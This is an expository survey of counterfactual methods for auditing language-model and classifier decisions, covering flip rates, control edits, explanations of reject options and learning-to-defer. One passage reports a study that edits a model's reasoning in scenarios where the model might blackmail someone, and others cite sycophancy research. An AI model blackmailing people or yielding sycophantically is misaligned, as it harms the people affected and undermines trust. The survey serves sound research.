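To produce better training data, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. A simple classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 80 per cent of new originals correctly but only 51 per cent of revised ones, about the same as guessing. It relied on words such as "horror", which tends to appear in negative reviews, and "romantic",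 which tends to appear in positive ones, and the workers had no reason to change these words. Training on both versions raised accuracy to 84 per cent on originals and 87 per cent on revised reviews, while training on the same total number of reviews without revisions gave 85 and 54 per cent. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that this method is limited because workers who rely on simple patterns change only a few of the features that matter.

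*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which experts made small changes to questions from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. A contrast set is a group of such variants around one original, and a model is consistent on it only if it gets every member right. When two members have different correct answers, a model fails if it decides them alike. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on only 39 per cent of the sets. The edits made little difference to people, who scored 94.3 per cent on original film reviews and 93.9 on edited ones. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is in the wrong place but can't confirm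 that it is in the right one, because nobody can write and label every possible variant.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) explains a classifier's decision by finding an edit to the text that changes the decision, whether or not it was correct. The program blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, has a second network fill the gaps to suit the other decision, and searches for the smallest share of blanks that works. It changed the decision on every film review tested, editing about 17 per cent of the words on average. In one enthusiastic review, changing only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, made the classifier call the review negative. Ratings appeared so often among the smallest edits that the classifier had probably learned to rely on the score and ignore much of the review. When people edited the same reviews,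 only about 30 per cent of the words they changed were ones MiCE also changed, which is not surprising, since the people were trying to change what the review meant.

Large language models now do much of the editing. *iFlip* (2026) refines each edit over several rounds of feedback, and reports that earlier programs often changed only some of the words that name a thing, which left the decision unchanged. *RePair* (2026) combines found and edited pairs by taking a wrong result that a search system returned and editing only the attribute that caused the mistake. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) finds that models edit Swahili and Arabic texts quite differently from English, German and Spanish ones, so a method that works in English may need new checks in other languages.

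Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also had a language model propose which properties to test. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In one pair, two loan applications differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other.

### From an edit to a flip rate

One pair shows that a property can matter, but an auditor needs many pairs made in the same way to learn how often it does. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read application letters, and an auditor wants to know whether the model treats self-employed people differently. The auditor takes 100 letters from salaried applicants and changes "salaried" to "self-employed" in each.

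A second reader then checks that nothing else changed. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model must leave even awkward phrasing alone and may declare an edit impossible. A separate model judges each rewrite. If a rewrite fails, it is corrected once and judged again, and the researchers discard it if it fails a second time. The check that Arcuschin and colleagues used removed 42 per cent of their candidate properties. They also cite evidence that language models are unreliable at writing minimal counterfactuals for their own decisions, which is a reason to use a separate editor.

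Next the auditor runs the system several times on both versions, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. If the model approves a letter nine times out of ten, two runs on the same letter will give different decisions 18 per cent of the time. Taking the majority decision from three runs on each version reduces this to about 5 per cent, but it doesn't help with a letter that the model approves half the time.

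The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes after the edit. Write $f(x_i)$ for the decision on letter $i$ and $e(x_i)$ for the edited letter. Then

$$\text{flip rate}(e) = \frac{\text{number of letters with } f(e(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)}{n}.$$

Ross and colleagues use the same name for the share of texts that their program flipped. The program could make any edit that worked, so their figure measures validity rather than dependence on one property.

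A flip rate doesn't show which of the two decisions was right. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which compares a model's judgements of clean and garbled text, describes it as a measure of stability, not correctness. A flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Forty flips could be 35 new refusals and five new approvals, or 20 of each, and only the first suggests that the lender's model disfavours self-employed applicants. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) therefore counts only flips in a direction the researchers fixed beforehand. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which tests whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from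 majority religions.

### The control edit

Language models are sensitive to wording, so some decisions will flip after any edit. An auditor can measure how many with a control edit, which changes about as much text as the real edit but should not affect the decision. For example, the auditor could change "about a loan" to "regarding a loan" in the same 100 letters.

Suppose 40 of the 100 decisions flip after the real edit and 12 after the control. The auditor can then attribute 28 percentage points to self-employment, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points either way if the two sets of flips are independent. The auditor can't identify which particular letters make up the 28, because nobody can tell which of the 40 would have flipped after any edit.

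The control can reverse a conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9 per cent of the answers by DeepSeek-R1, a language model, changed. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, 14.1 per cent changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without that control, the first result would have looked like a serious sensitivity to gender. They also repeated an earlier study of how two Llama models advise patients, with controls added. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect, and none of those involved gender.

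Paraphrase controls that alter more of the text can flip more decisions. On one question in that study, paraphrases that altered 5 per cent of the text flipped 6 per cent of decisions, while those that altered 60 per cent flipped 14 per cent. A control can therefore hide a real effect if it alters too much text, or create a false one if it alters too little. Repeated runs of the unedited text are not a substitute for a paraphrase control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant against the paraphrase control.

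To check that such a strict comparison could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 96 per cent for the larger, far above the control. *Framing Matters* (2026) also found that two ways of reframing a decision produced more flips than a paraphrase did, by 21 and 9 points on average, but that making the story more vivid did not.

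Some studies use controls other than a paraphrase. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), which studies whether models give in to peer pressure, uses a placebo that asserts option E when the question offers only A to D. Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays a conversation in which a user disagrees with the model's moral verdict, and compares it with the same conversation without the user's line. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on cases where the model's own repeated answers had been split than on cases where they had all agreed. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on ten borderline cases and 26 points across all 240. An auditor who picks mostly borderline letters will therefore get a much higher flip rate from the same lender.

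Flip rates can also miss real effects. If an edit lowers the probability of approval from 95 to 85 per cent, the decision stays the same. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject female consistently moved the model away from "professor", but it added only 0.7 percentage points to the flip rate. If the system's probabilities are available, an auditor should compare those as well.

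The same calculation works for deferral, where a flip means that a different person or model decides the case. It can show, for instance, whether adding one keyword is enough to send a query to a larger model.

### When the edit changes something else

This method fails mainly when an edit changes something besides the property being tested. A control accounts for sensitivity to rewording in general, but not for a second change that occurs every time the property is edited.

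Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show this with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although they hadn't asked it to. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if opening with a vowel lowered the score. They correct for this by having the text rewritten a second time, back to a vowel, and comparing the two rewrites. Neither rewrite had typos and both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared. This method works if the rewriting model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, on average, and if the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the property being tested.

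A second reader may not notice the extra change. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) examines a test that checks whether a model has memorised a sentence by comparing the original with a version that differs by one word. The original was more predictable to the models in at least 92 per cent of pairs. If memorisation were the cause, the gap would have grown with the number of copies of the sentence in the training data, but it did not grow up to about a thousand copies. The original word was just more natural. For example, Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and "rather a week" is odder English whether or not the model was trained on Austen.

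An unnatural edit can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) altered sentences in a model's written reasoning in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone. Handwritten replacements changed its behaviour little, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

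Sometimes an edit can't change one property without changing another. A new first name can alter the reader's impression of an applicant's gender, ethnicity and age. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a text has this problem to some degree, because a text can only convey a property to the model through particular words. One response is to express the property in several ways, as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they varied gender through pronouns, first names and explicit labels. If every version moves decisions the same way, the property is a likelier cause than any one choice of words.

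### Pairs inside a network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use pairs to look for the place where it represents a decision. As a neural network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Write $h(x)$ for the activations at one layer. Given $n$ pairs in which the model approved $x_i^{+}$ and refused $x_i^{-}$, the average difference is

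$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right].$$

Whatever the two members of each pair have in common cancels out, so $v$ is a candidate for the model's internal representation of approval.

It is only a candidate, because $v$ contains everything that differs consistently within the pairs. If every approved letter contains "salaried" and every refused one contains "self-employed", $v$ may represent employment rather than approval. Varied pairs reduce this risk. *RARE* (2026), which changes the facts a model outputs by altering its activations, uses a language model to write five wordings of each question. It combines each wording once with the original answer and once with the replacement, so only the answer differs within each pair.

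The candidate $v$ then needs to be tested by intervention. A researcher can add $v$ to the activations for a refused letter and see whether the model approves it, then remove $v$ from those for an approved letter and see whether approval becomes less likely. As a control, the researcher can add a random list of numbers of the same size. The researcher should also check that unrelated answers stay the same, since a change that disrupts the whole network could also flip a decision. RARE includes such a check, using a neighbouring question whose answer the edit should not change. For hiring decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and Marks as confirming that a model's internal representations of demographic traits cause biases similar to those they found by editing applications.

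## Explaining why a model declined to decide

A model with a reject option declines to decide a case $x$ when its certainty $r(x)$ is below a threshold $\theta$. The certainty can be the probability of the model's preferred answer, as in the postcode example, or any other number that rises as the model becomes surer. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, proposed explaining a rejection with a counterfactual, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on explaining rejections at all. They look for the altered case $x'$ that solves

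$$\min_{x'} \sum_k |x_k - x'_k| \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') \ge \theta.$$

This resembles the search for an ordinary counterfactual, except that it looks for any decision the model would make with enough certainty, rather than a particular decision such as approval.

### Two ways out

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. It approves the application if the probability is at least 70 per cent, refuses it if the probability is 30 per cent or less, and otherwise refers it to a loan officer. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the model estimates a probability of 55 per cent, so the application goes to the officer.

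Many models add up the contributions of the features as log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 55 per cent chance has 0.2, and a 70 per cent chance has about 0.85. A 30 per cent chance of repaying, which is a 70 per cent chance of default, has −0.85. The model therefore decides the case itself if the log-odds are at least 0.85 in either direction. If every £1,000 of income adds 0.05, the applicant has two ways to avoid the officer:

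| Change in log-odds | Income needed | What the model would decide |
|---|---|---|
| up by 0.65 | £43,000 | approval |
| down by 1.05 | £9,000 | refusal |

The formula returns £43,000 only because that happens to be the smaller change. If the model had given the applicant a 45 per cent chance of repaying, the smaller change would have been a pay cut of £13,000, and the formula would have returned that even though it leads to a refusal. An explanation of a rejection must therefore include the label the altered case would get. Better still, the software can solve the problem once for each label and report the answer that fits the applicant's question.

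The threshold matters as much as the income. At a threshold of 90 per cent, automatic approval requires log-odds of 2.2, so the applicant would have to earn about £70,000. Even an income of zero would not lead to an automatic refusal.

### Unclear cases and unfamiliar ones

This applicant's case is ambiguous because it resembles both the people who repaid and the people who did not. An explanation can identify what would make the case clear enough to decide. More cases of the same kind would not help the lender much, but a new kind of information might. Sokol and colleagues note that adding a feature can separate groups that used to overlap, though the model then needs more training data.

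A model declines other cases because they are unlike those it was trained on. For example, a lender may have dealt with very few applicants whose whole income is in a foreign currency. Such an applicant needs to know what is unusual about the application. A similar but more familiar application is a useful comparison, but it would be odd to offer it as advice, since there may be nothing wrong with being paid in dollars. Instead, the lender should probably gather more cases of this kind. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, suggest that data scientists could use explanations of uncertainty to find groups that are under-represented in the training data, for example by age or race.

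A single certainty score can mix the two reasons. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues work with learning vector quantization, a method that stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each new case the label of the nearest one. One of their certainty measures is relative similarity,

$$r(x) = \frac{d_- - d_+}{d_- + d_+},$$

where $d_+$ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and $d_-$ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. It is close to 0 when the case is about equally far from both, and also when it is very far from both.

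Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from one blood reading, with a healthy prototype at 10, an ill one at 20, and a threshold of 0.3:

| Reading | $d_+$ | $d_-$ | Certainty | Nearest reading the model would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 20.25 | 30.25 | 0.20 | 14.2 (healthy) |
| 120 | 10,000 | 12,100 | 0.10 | 47.5 (ill) |

For the model to decide, the reading of 14.5 would have to move away from the boundary between healthy and ill, which is at 15, and the reading of 120 would have to move towards it. A doctor who hears only that the model would have decided at 47.5 may miss the important point that 120 is unlike anything the model was built on and could be a laboratory error.

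Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues also use the distance to the decision boundary as a certainty measure. Under that measure, the model would be extremely certain about the reading of 120 and would diagnose the patient as ill. The choice of $r$ therefore determines which kinds of doubt can lead to a rejection, and an explanation should state which kind the measure detects.

### Computing the change

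For prototype models, Artelt and colleagues can compute the counterfactual exactly under two of their three certainty measures, relative similarity and boundary distance. For each prototype, the software finds the closest case that the model would confidently assign to it, then keeps the closest of these cases. Under these two measures, each search is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one, and the software doesn't need random restarts. The searches aren't convex under the third measure, class probability. For that measure, the researchers offer either a general search or an approximation that always returns a case the model would decide, though perhaps not the closest one.

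Every prototype has a label, so the software already finds the closest case for each label before it discards all but one. With almost no extra computation, it could report both changes to the input that would lead the model to decide instead of defer.

The researchers tested the method on data about wine, breast cancer, liver fibrosis and chromosomal abnormalities, with 12 to 30 features each. On average, the counterfactuals changed 2 to 4 features when the method used boundary distance, 4 to 13 when it used relative similarity, and most of the features when it used class probabilities.

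They also tested whether the explanations identified the real cause of a rejection. They added random noise to 30 per cent of the features, kept the cases that the model had decided before the noise and rejected after it, and counted how many of the noisy features each counterfactual changed. The counterfactuals changed 96 to 100 per cent of the noisy features with relative similarity, and 45 to 72 per cent with boundary distance.

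Such figures need care because the test favours long explanations. Picking the nearest non-rejected case from the training data recovered 100 per cent, but only because that case differed from the original in nearly every feature. The test also requires a complete diagnosis of what went wrong, which a counterfactual need not provide. If noise disturbs three measurements and correcting one is enough for the model to decide, the smallest change includes only that one. The counterfactual is then correct, although it omits the other two.

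Most models have no prototypes. For these, *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) proposes a method that only needs to be able to run the system. The method generates many cases close to the rejected one, records which of them the system also rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above £43,000, so people can read it. The explanation is either a list of the tree's most important features or the smallest change that moves the case to a branch where the tree predicts no rejection.

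They tested the method with three kinds of classifier on the same four datasets. They measured certainty by credibility, which compares a new case with past cases they had set aside. If only 3 of 99 such cases fit their true label as badly as the new case fits its best label, the new case has a credibility of 3/100. Here the fit depends only on the classifier's probabilities, so a strange case that the classifier confidently mislabels would still get a high credibility. The experiments therefore mostly concern ambiguity.

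They repeated the noise test, with much weaker results:

| Explanation | Features named, on average | Disturbed features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.5 to 1.4 | 4 to 50% |
| Feature importance | 1.1 to 5.2 | 18 to 58% |

Part of the gap comes from length, since an explanation that names one feature can't recover several. Artelt and colleagues give this as one reason for the low scores, and add that the tree seemed too insensitive to the noise. In some settings the tree was wrong. With a nearest-neighbour classifier on the fibrosis data, it agreed that the original case should be rejected only 31 per cent of the time. Some counterfactuals also changed nothing, since the average was below one feature.

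A more basic problem is that a counterfactual read off a tree describes the tree's behavior, so the system might still decline to decide the altered case. The published tests measure how often the tree was right about the original case, not how often the system decided the altered one. Running the system on the altered case would show whether the system decides it, and would take little extra computation.

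### Changes that would not have helped

A semifactual describes a change that would not have altered the outcome. For example, the file of the applicant with a 55 per cent chance of repaying would still have gone to the officer if they had earned £10,000 more. The extra income would have raised the log-odds to 0.7 and the probability to about 67 per cent, which is still below the 70 per cent threshold.

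Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, turned this idea into a search. They want an altered case that the model still rejects, but with at least as much certainty as the original. Without this second condition, the software could give the applicant a useless statement such as "even if your case had been less clear, the model would not have decided it". They also want the change to be large and to involve few features. The software minimises

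$$C_1\max(r(x') - \theta, 0) + C_2\max(r(x) - r(x'), 0) + C_3\max(m - \mu, 0) - C_4\lVert x' - x\rVert + C_5\,u.$$

The first two terms penalise altered cases that the model would decide and altered cases that are less certain than the original. $m$ is the number of features changed, $\mu$ is the number allowed without penalty, and the minus sign before $C_4$ rewards distance. The last term provides variety. After finding one semifactual, the software records which features changed, and $u$ counts how many of them the next semifactual changes again. The applicant might then hear one statement about income, another about savings and a third about time in the job.

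Artelt and Hammer computed three semifactuals per case, using the same classifiers and datasets as in the study of local trees. Each semifactual changed about one feature, and the three hardly ever overlapped. In most settings at least 80 per cent met the conditions, but with one classifier the share fell to 40 per cent on the fibrosis data and 49 per cent on the chromosome data. In the noise test, the semifactuals included only 8 to 21 per cent of the disturbed features. A low figure is desirable because a semifactual should identify features that did not cause the rejection. But this is weak evidence, since explanations with one randomly chosen feature each would also miss most of the disturbed features.

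Artelt and Hammer say that a semifactual can save people effort by showing them what isn't worth changing, especially alongside a counterfactual that shows them what is, but that it can also persuade them that nothing they do would matter. A lender could truthfully list three changes that would have made no difference and omit the one that would have. The search also doesn't check whether the altered cases are realistic, and an applicant learns very little from an impossible "even if".

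None of these three studies tested the explanations on people. Artelt, Visser and Hammer returned to the subject in the journal article *I do not know! but why?* (2023). According to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), that article sets out a general framework that covers counterfactual, semifactual and factual explanations.

### Searching among realistic cases

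All the searches described so far can return a case that could never occur. With images, the result is likely to resemble an adversarial example. Antorán and colleagues avoid this with a method called Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE).

CLUE relies on a second network, a variational autoencoder, that has learned to compress each case into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and to rebuild the case from it. Because the network has only learned to rebuild realistic cases, most codes produce something that looks like the training data. The software starts from the code of the uncertain case $x_0$ and adjusts the code $z$ to minimise

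$$H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x_0),$$

where $g(z)$ is the rebuilt case, $H$ is the classifier's uncertainty about it and $d$ is the distance from the original. In one of their examples, a badly drawn digit comes back with its lower part corrected. A direct step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest produces what looks like noise instead.

For an unfamiliar case, this search finds the closest familiar one, so CLUE suits such cases better than a search that only moves away from a boundary. The classifiers in the study are Bayesian neural networks, which use many plausible sets of weights instead of one and can therefore separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

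Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on law-school grades, wine quality, credit default, reoffending and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they treated roughly the 20 per cent most uncertain cases as rejected and explained only those. It is hard to tell from real data whether an explanation has removed a real source of doubt or just misled the classifier. They therefore trained another generator on the real data, used it to produce artificial cases, and trained the classifier and CLUE on those. The true ambiguity of each artificial case can be calculated from the generator, so they could avoid giving credit to altered cases that only exploit a weakness in the classifier.

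A single score, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, combined the amount of uncertainty removed with the size of the change to the input. On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes. Taking one step toward lower uncertainty scored 0.66 and 0.68, and U-FIDO, a method that replaces selected features with typical values, scored 0.38 and 0.50. On law-school grades, which have only four features, U-FIDO did better than CLUE for both kinds of uncertainty. CLUE scored best outright in four of the ten comparisons. It seems most useful for data with many features, such as images. In a separate study, it also helped graduate students predict where the classifier would be uncertain.

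CLUE depends on how good the generator is. A weak generator tidies up a messy digit just by compressing and rebuilding it, before the search begins. The explanation then highlights strokes that the generator couldn't reproduce, whether or not they made the classifier uncertain. In the experiments, more capable generators led to smaller changes.

Like the reject counterfactual, CLUE doesn't target a particular label. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) makes use of this by searching from many starting points, keeping every search within a distance $\delta$ of the original code. In one example, an uncertain 7 could become either a clear 7 or a clear 9. Seeing both images is more informative than seeing either alone, because together they show which labels the model was uncertain between. The searches usually find just one label when $\delta$ is small. A larger $\delta$ produces more labels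 and more certain images, but the images are less like the original. These experiments covered only the eight most uncertain digits in the test set.

Many of the results are near duplicates. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), by the same three researchers, adds a reward for variety, using the determinant from DiCE. This version, ∇-CLUE, shows the same range of options with fewer images, and the model is only slightly less certain about them.

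CLUE took 4.7 seconds per digit on average because it runs a new search each time. GLAM-CLUE learns a single change to the latent code that turns uncertain 4s into clear ones, and applies it to all of them. This took 0.024 seconds per digit, about 200 times faster than CLUE, after roughly 18 seconds of training. The best version produced results of about the same quality as CLUE's, but it learned from CLUE's own results, which take extra time to produce.

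Applying the same shift to every uncertain 4 summarises what those 4s have in common more than it explains any particular one. It would suit an auditor who wants to know where a model is uncertain. It also changes the label less often. The classifier labelled 98 per cent of GLAM-CLUE's results as 4s, against 87 per cent of CLUE's, so for about one uncertain 4 in eight, CLUE found a clearer image of another digit.

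### What is enough to keep a case undecided

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led the model to decide. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) look for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee that the model declines to decide, whatever values the other features take. Logicians call this an abductive explanation.

Suppose the lender's log-odds are the sum of three contributions:

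| Feature | Possible contribution | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 to 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Debts | −2.0 to 0 | −1.4 |
| Time in job | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

The total is 0.2, and the model declines to decide when the total is between −0.85 and 0.85. If income and debts stay as they are, the total can only vary between 0.1 and 0.4, so the file goes to the officer however long the applicant has been in the job. Fixing any single feature, or any other pair, would not guarantee this. The explanation is that the applicant's decent income and heavy debts nearly cancel out. This describes the ambiguity more directly than "you would have needed £13,000 more".

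Fernandes and Rocha's program, MINABRO, finds the smallest such set for linear models, which add up contributions in this way. An earlier method in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives the same guarantee but doesn't always find the smallest set. In theory, the problem can become extremely slow to solve as the number of features grows, but MINABRO averaged less than a fifth of a second per rejected case on each of ten datasets.

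The explanations can still be very long. On a dataset of spam emails, MINABRO needed 44 of 57 features on average to guarantee a rejection, compared with 28 to guarantee a decision. On a dataset of handwritten 3s and 8s, it needed 533 of 784 pixels for a rejection and 253 for a decision. Explanations of rejections were longer on seven of the ten datasets. Fernandes and Rocha suggest this is probably because a decision only requires the score to stay on one side of a threshold, while a rejection requires it to stay between two.

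A list of 533 pixels is not much use to a person. It is that long because the explanation is guaranteed to hold for every combination of values, including ones that never occur together in real life. Anchors, a popular program that relies on sampling, gave much shorter explanations, but without any guarantee. Its explanations of rejections on the 3s and 8s contained no pixels at all.

The experiments also show how much a rejection depends on somebody's choice of cost. Fernandes and Rocha set the two thresholds by minimising

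$$E + w\,R,$$

where $E$ is the share of cases the model gets wrong, $R$ is the share it rejects and $w$ is the cost of a rejection. They set $w$ to 0.24, but on credit-card data the model then rejected nobody in the test set, so they lowered it to 0.04 for those data. At the lower cost it rejected 0.35 per cent of cases. Each of those customers could get a correct account of how their features kept the score between the thresholds, but with the original cost the model would have decided all of them.

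### Letting the explanation set the rule

In the methods described so far, the model declines first and the explanation follows. Two recent proposals reverse the order. *L2loRe*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, measures certainty by the distance between a case and its counterfactual. If a tiny change to the case would reverse the decision, the model is uncertain and should decline. The nearest counterfactual then both triggers the rejection and explains it. On its own, this distance would probably miss unfamiliar cases, as the distance to the boundary does, because a very strange case can be far from any case with a different decision.

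In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should decline to decide whenever it can't give a good explanation, even if it is certain of its answer. A model can be confident and correct for a bad reason, as when a film review classifier relies on the word "horror". The usual reject rules accept such predictions.

The program REX judges explanations that score how much each feature contributed to a decision. It learns from examples that people have marked as good or poor, and from two automatic measures. Faithfulness measures whether the high-scoring features drive the decision, and stability measures whether repeated attempts give similar explanations. If the explanation's predicted quality is too low, the model withholds both the decision and the explanation, and a person takes over.

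REX was tested against human judgements using a model that estimates the chance that a shot in football results in a goal. Five people rated the model's explanation for each of 1,050 shots. REX scored 0.64 at separating good explanations from poor ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rejecting by the model's confidence scored 0.46, and rejecting shots unlike those in the training data scored 0.39, so these ordinary reasons for declining did not predict whether people would accept the explanation. On five other datasets, with mostly simulated judgements, REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99.

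A score of 0.64 is modest, especially as the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed. Relying on what people find convincing is also risky, because they may give an explanation a low rating when the model's reasoning is sound but surprising. REX would then hand over a decision that the model should have made. Stradiotti and colleagues accept that REX needs good human ratings and does nothing to prevent wrong answers, and they suggest combining it with an ordinary reject rule.

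With such a combination, the same file could go to the loan officer because the model was unsure, because the applicant was unlike anyone in the records, or because the model could not produce an acceptable reason. A pay rise might resolve the model's uncertainty in the first case, but it might do nothing for an applicant whose file REX had sent to the officer, because the model may already have been certain about that applicant.

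## Explaining why a case went to a human

Every rule in the previous section depends only on the model, so a lender that replaced an excellent loan officer with a careless one would still send the same files to that officer. Learning to defer also accounts for how well the expert is likely to do. This should improve decisions, but it makes deferrals harder to explain because some of the reasons for them are no longer in the file.

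### The ideal rule

Suppose a hospital has a model that reads chest X-rays and can pass any scan to a radiologist. For a scan $x$, write $p_m(x)$ for the chance that the model's best answer is right, $p_e(x)$ for the chance that the radiologist's answer is right, and $c(x)$ for the cost of asking the radiologist. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the expected losses are

$$\text{keep: } 1 - p_m(x), \qquad \text{defer: } 1 - p_e(x) + c(x).$$

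Deferring is better when its expected loss is smaller, which is when

$$p_e(x) - c(x) > p_m(x).$$

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that comparing the two chances is optimal when asking carries no penalty, and notes that a penalty is easy to add. The penalty has to be in the same units as errors, so somebody at the hospital has to judge how many consultations are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. A penalty of 0.05 means that twenty consultations are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. If $p_e$ and $c$ are the same for every scan, the rule reduces to a certainty threshold.

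Suppose the model has a 0.78 chance of reading a particular scan correctly, the radiologist has a 0.85 chance, and asking costs 0.05. Deferring is worth 0.80, which is more than 0.78, so the scan goes to the radiologist. The table shows how easily this can change:

| Situation | Model | Radiologist | Cost | Radiologist minus cost | Who reads the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | radiologist |
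| Consultations cost more | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.77 | model |
| Radiologist is less accurate | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 | model |
| An earlier scan helps only the model | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | model |
| An earlier scan helps both | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | radiologist |

The scan is identical in the first three rows, but it went to a radiologist only in the first and stayed with the model in the other two. The hospital may well be right if it tells the patient that the scan went to a radiologist because the lower left lung was hard to see, but the lung was just as hard to see in all three rows. An explanation that mentions only the case can therefore mislead, because it leaves out other facts that were just as necessary for the deferral.

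The last two rows show a different problem. A search that uses only the model's certainty would report that the model would have kept the case if it had had an earlier scan for comparison. This is correct if the earlier scan doesn't help the radiologist, but wrong if it raises the radiologist's chance to 0.90. The hospital therefore needs to know how the scan affects both the model and the radiologist.

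A change that makes things worse can also move a case across the deferral boundary. If the scan had been blurrier, the model's chance might have dropped to 0.76 and the radiologist's to 0.80. Deferring would then be worth 0.75, less than the model's 0.76, so the model would have kept the scan. The counterfactual "The model would have read your scan itself if the picture had been worse" is valid and may even be the closest one, but patients should not act on it.

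Sometimes the reason for deferring isn't in the model's input. Mozannar and Sontag allow for experts who have information that the model lacks, for instance because of privacy rules. A radiologist may be more accurate because they can talk to the patient, and no edit to the scan will reveal that advantage. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* addresses a related problem in training. If past decisions depended on something missing from the records, estimates of which action works better can be biased. The method therefore trains on upper and lower bounds for what each action would have achieved, instead of a single estimate.

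### Several experts, unequal errors and full queues

When a system can defer to more than one expert, its choice can depend on what information each would receive. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose an expert and a source of extra information together, before seeing what the source contains. They show that an expert who would be a worse choice without the extra information can be the best choice with it, if the information reduces that expert's errors enough to justify the fee for obtaining it.

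Suppose radiologist A is right 85 per cent of the time without the earlier scan and 86 per cent with it, while radiologist B improves from 82 to 92 per cent. Both charge the same, and fetching the earlier scan costs 0.03, where a correct reading is worth 1. Choosing A is worth 0.85 without the earlier scan and 0.83 with it. Choosing B is worth 0.89 with it, so the case goes to B. If the hospital had lost the earlier scan, the case would have gone to A. The explanation "We chose B because B is better at reading scans like yours" would be false, since A is better at reading the new scan alone.

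The simple rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that this is often unrealistic, as in medicine, where a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Suppose the model's answer for the scan is pneumonia. Its only possible error is then a false alarm, which has a 0.22 chance. The radiologist has a 0.12 chance of missing a pneumonia and a 0.03 chance of raising a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.22 for the model and 0.63 for the radiologist, even before adding the cost of asking. The model should therefore keep the scan, although the radiologist is more likely to be right.

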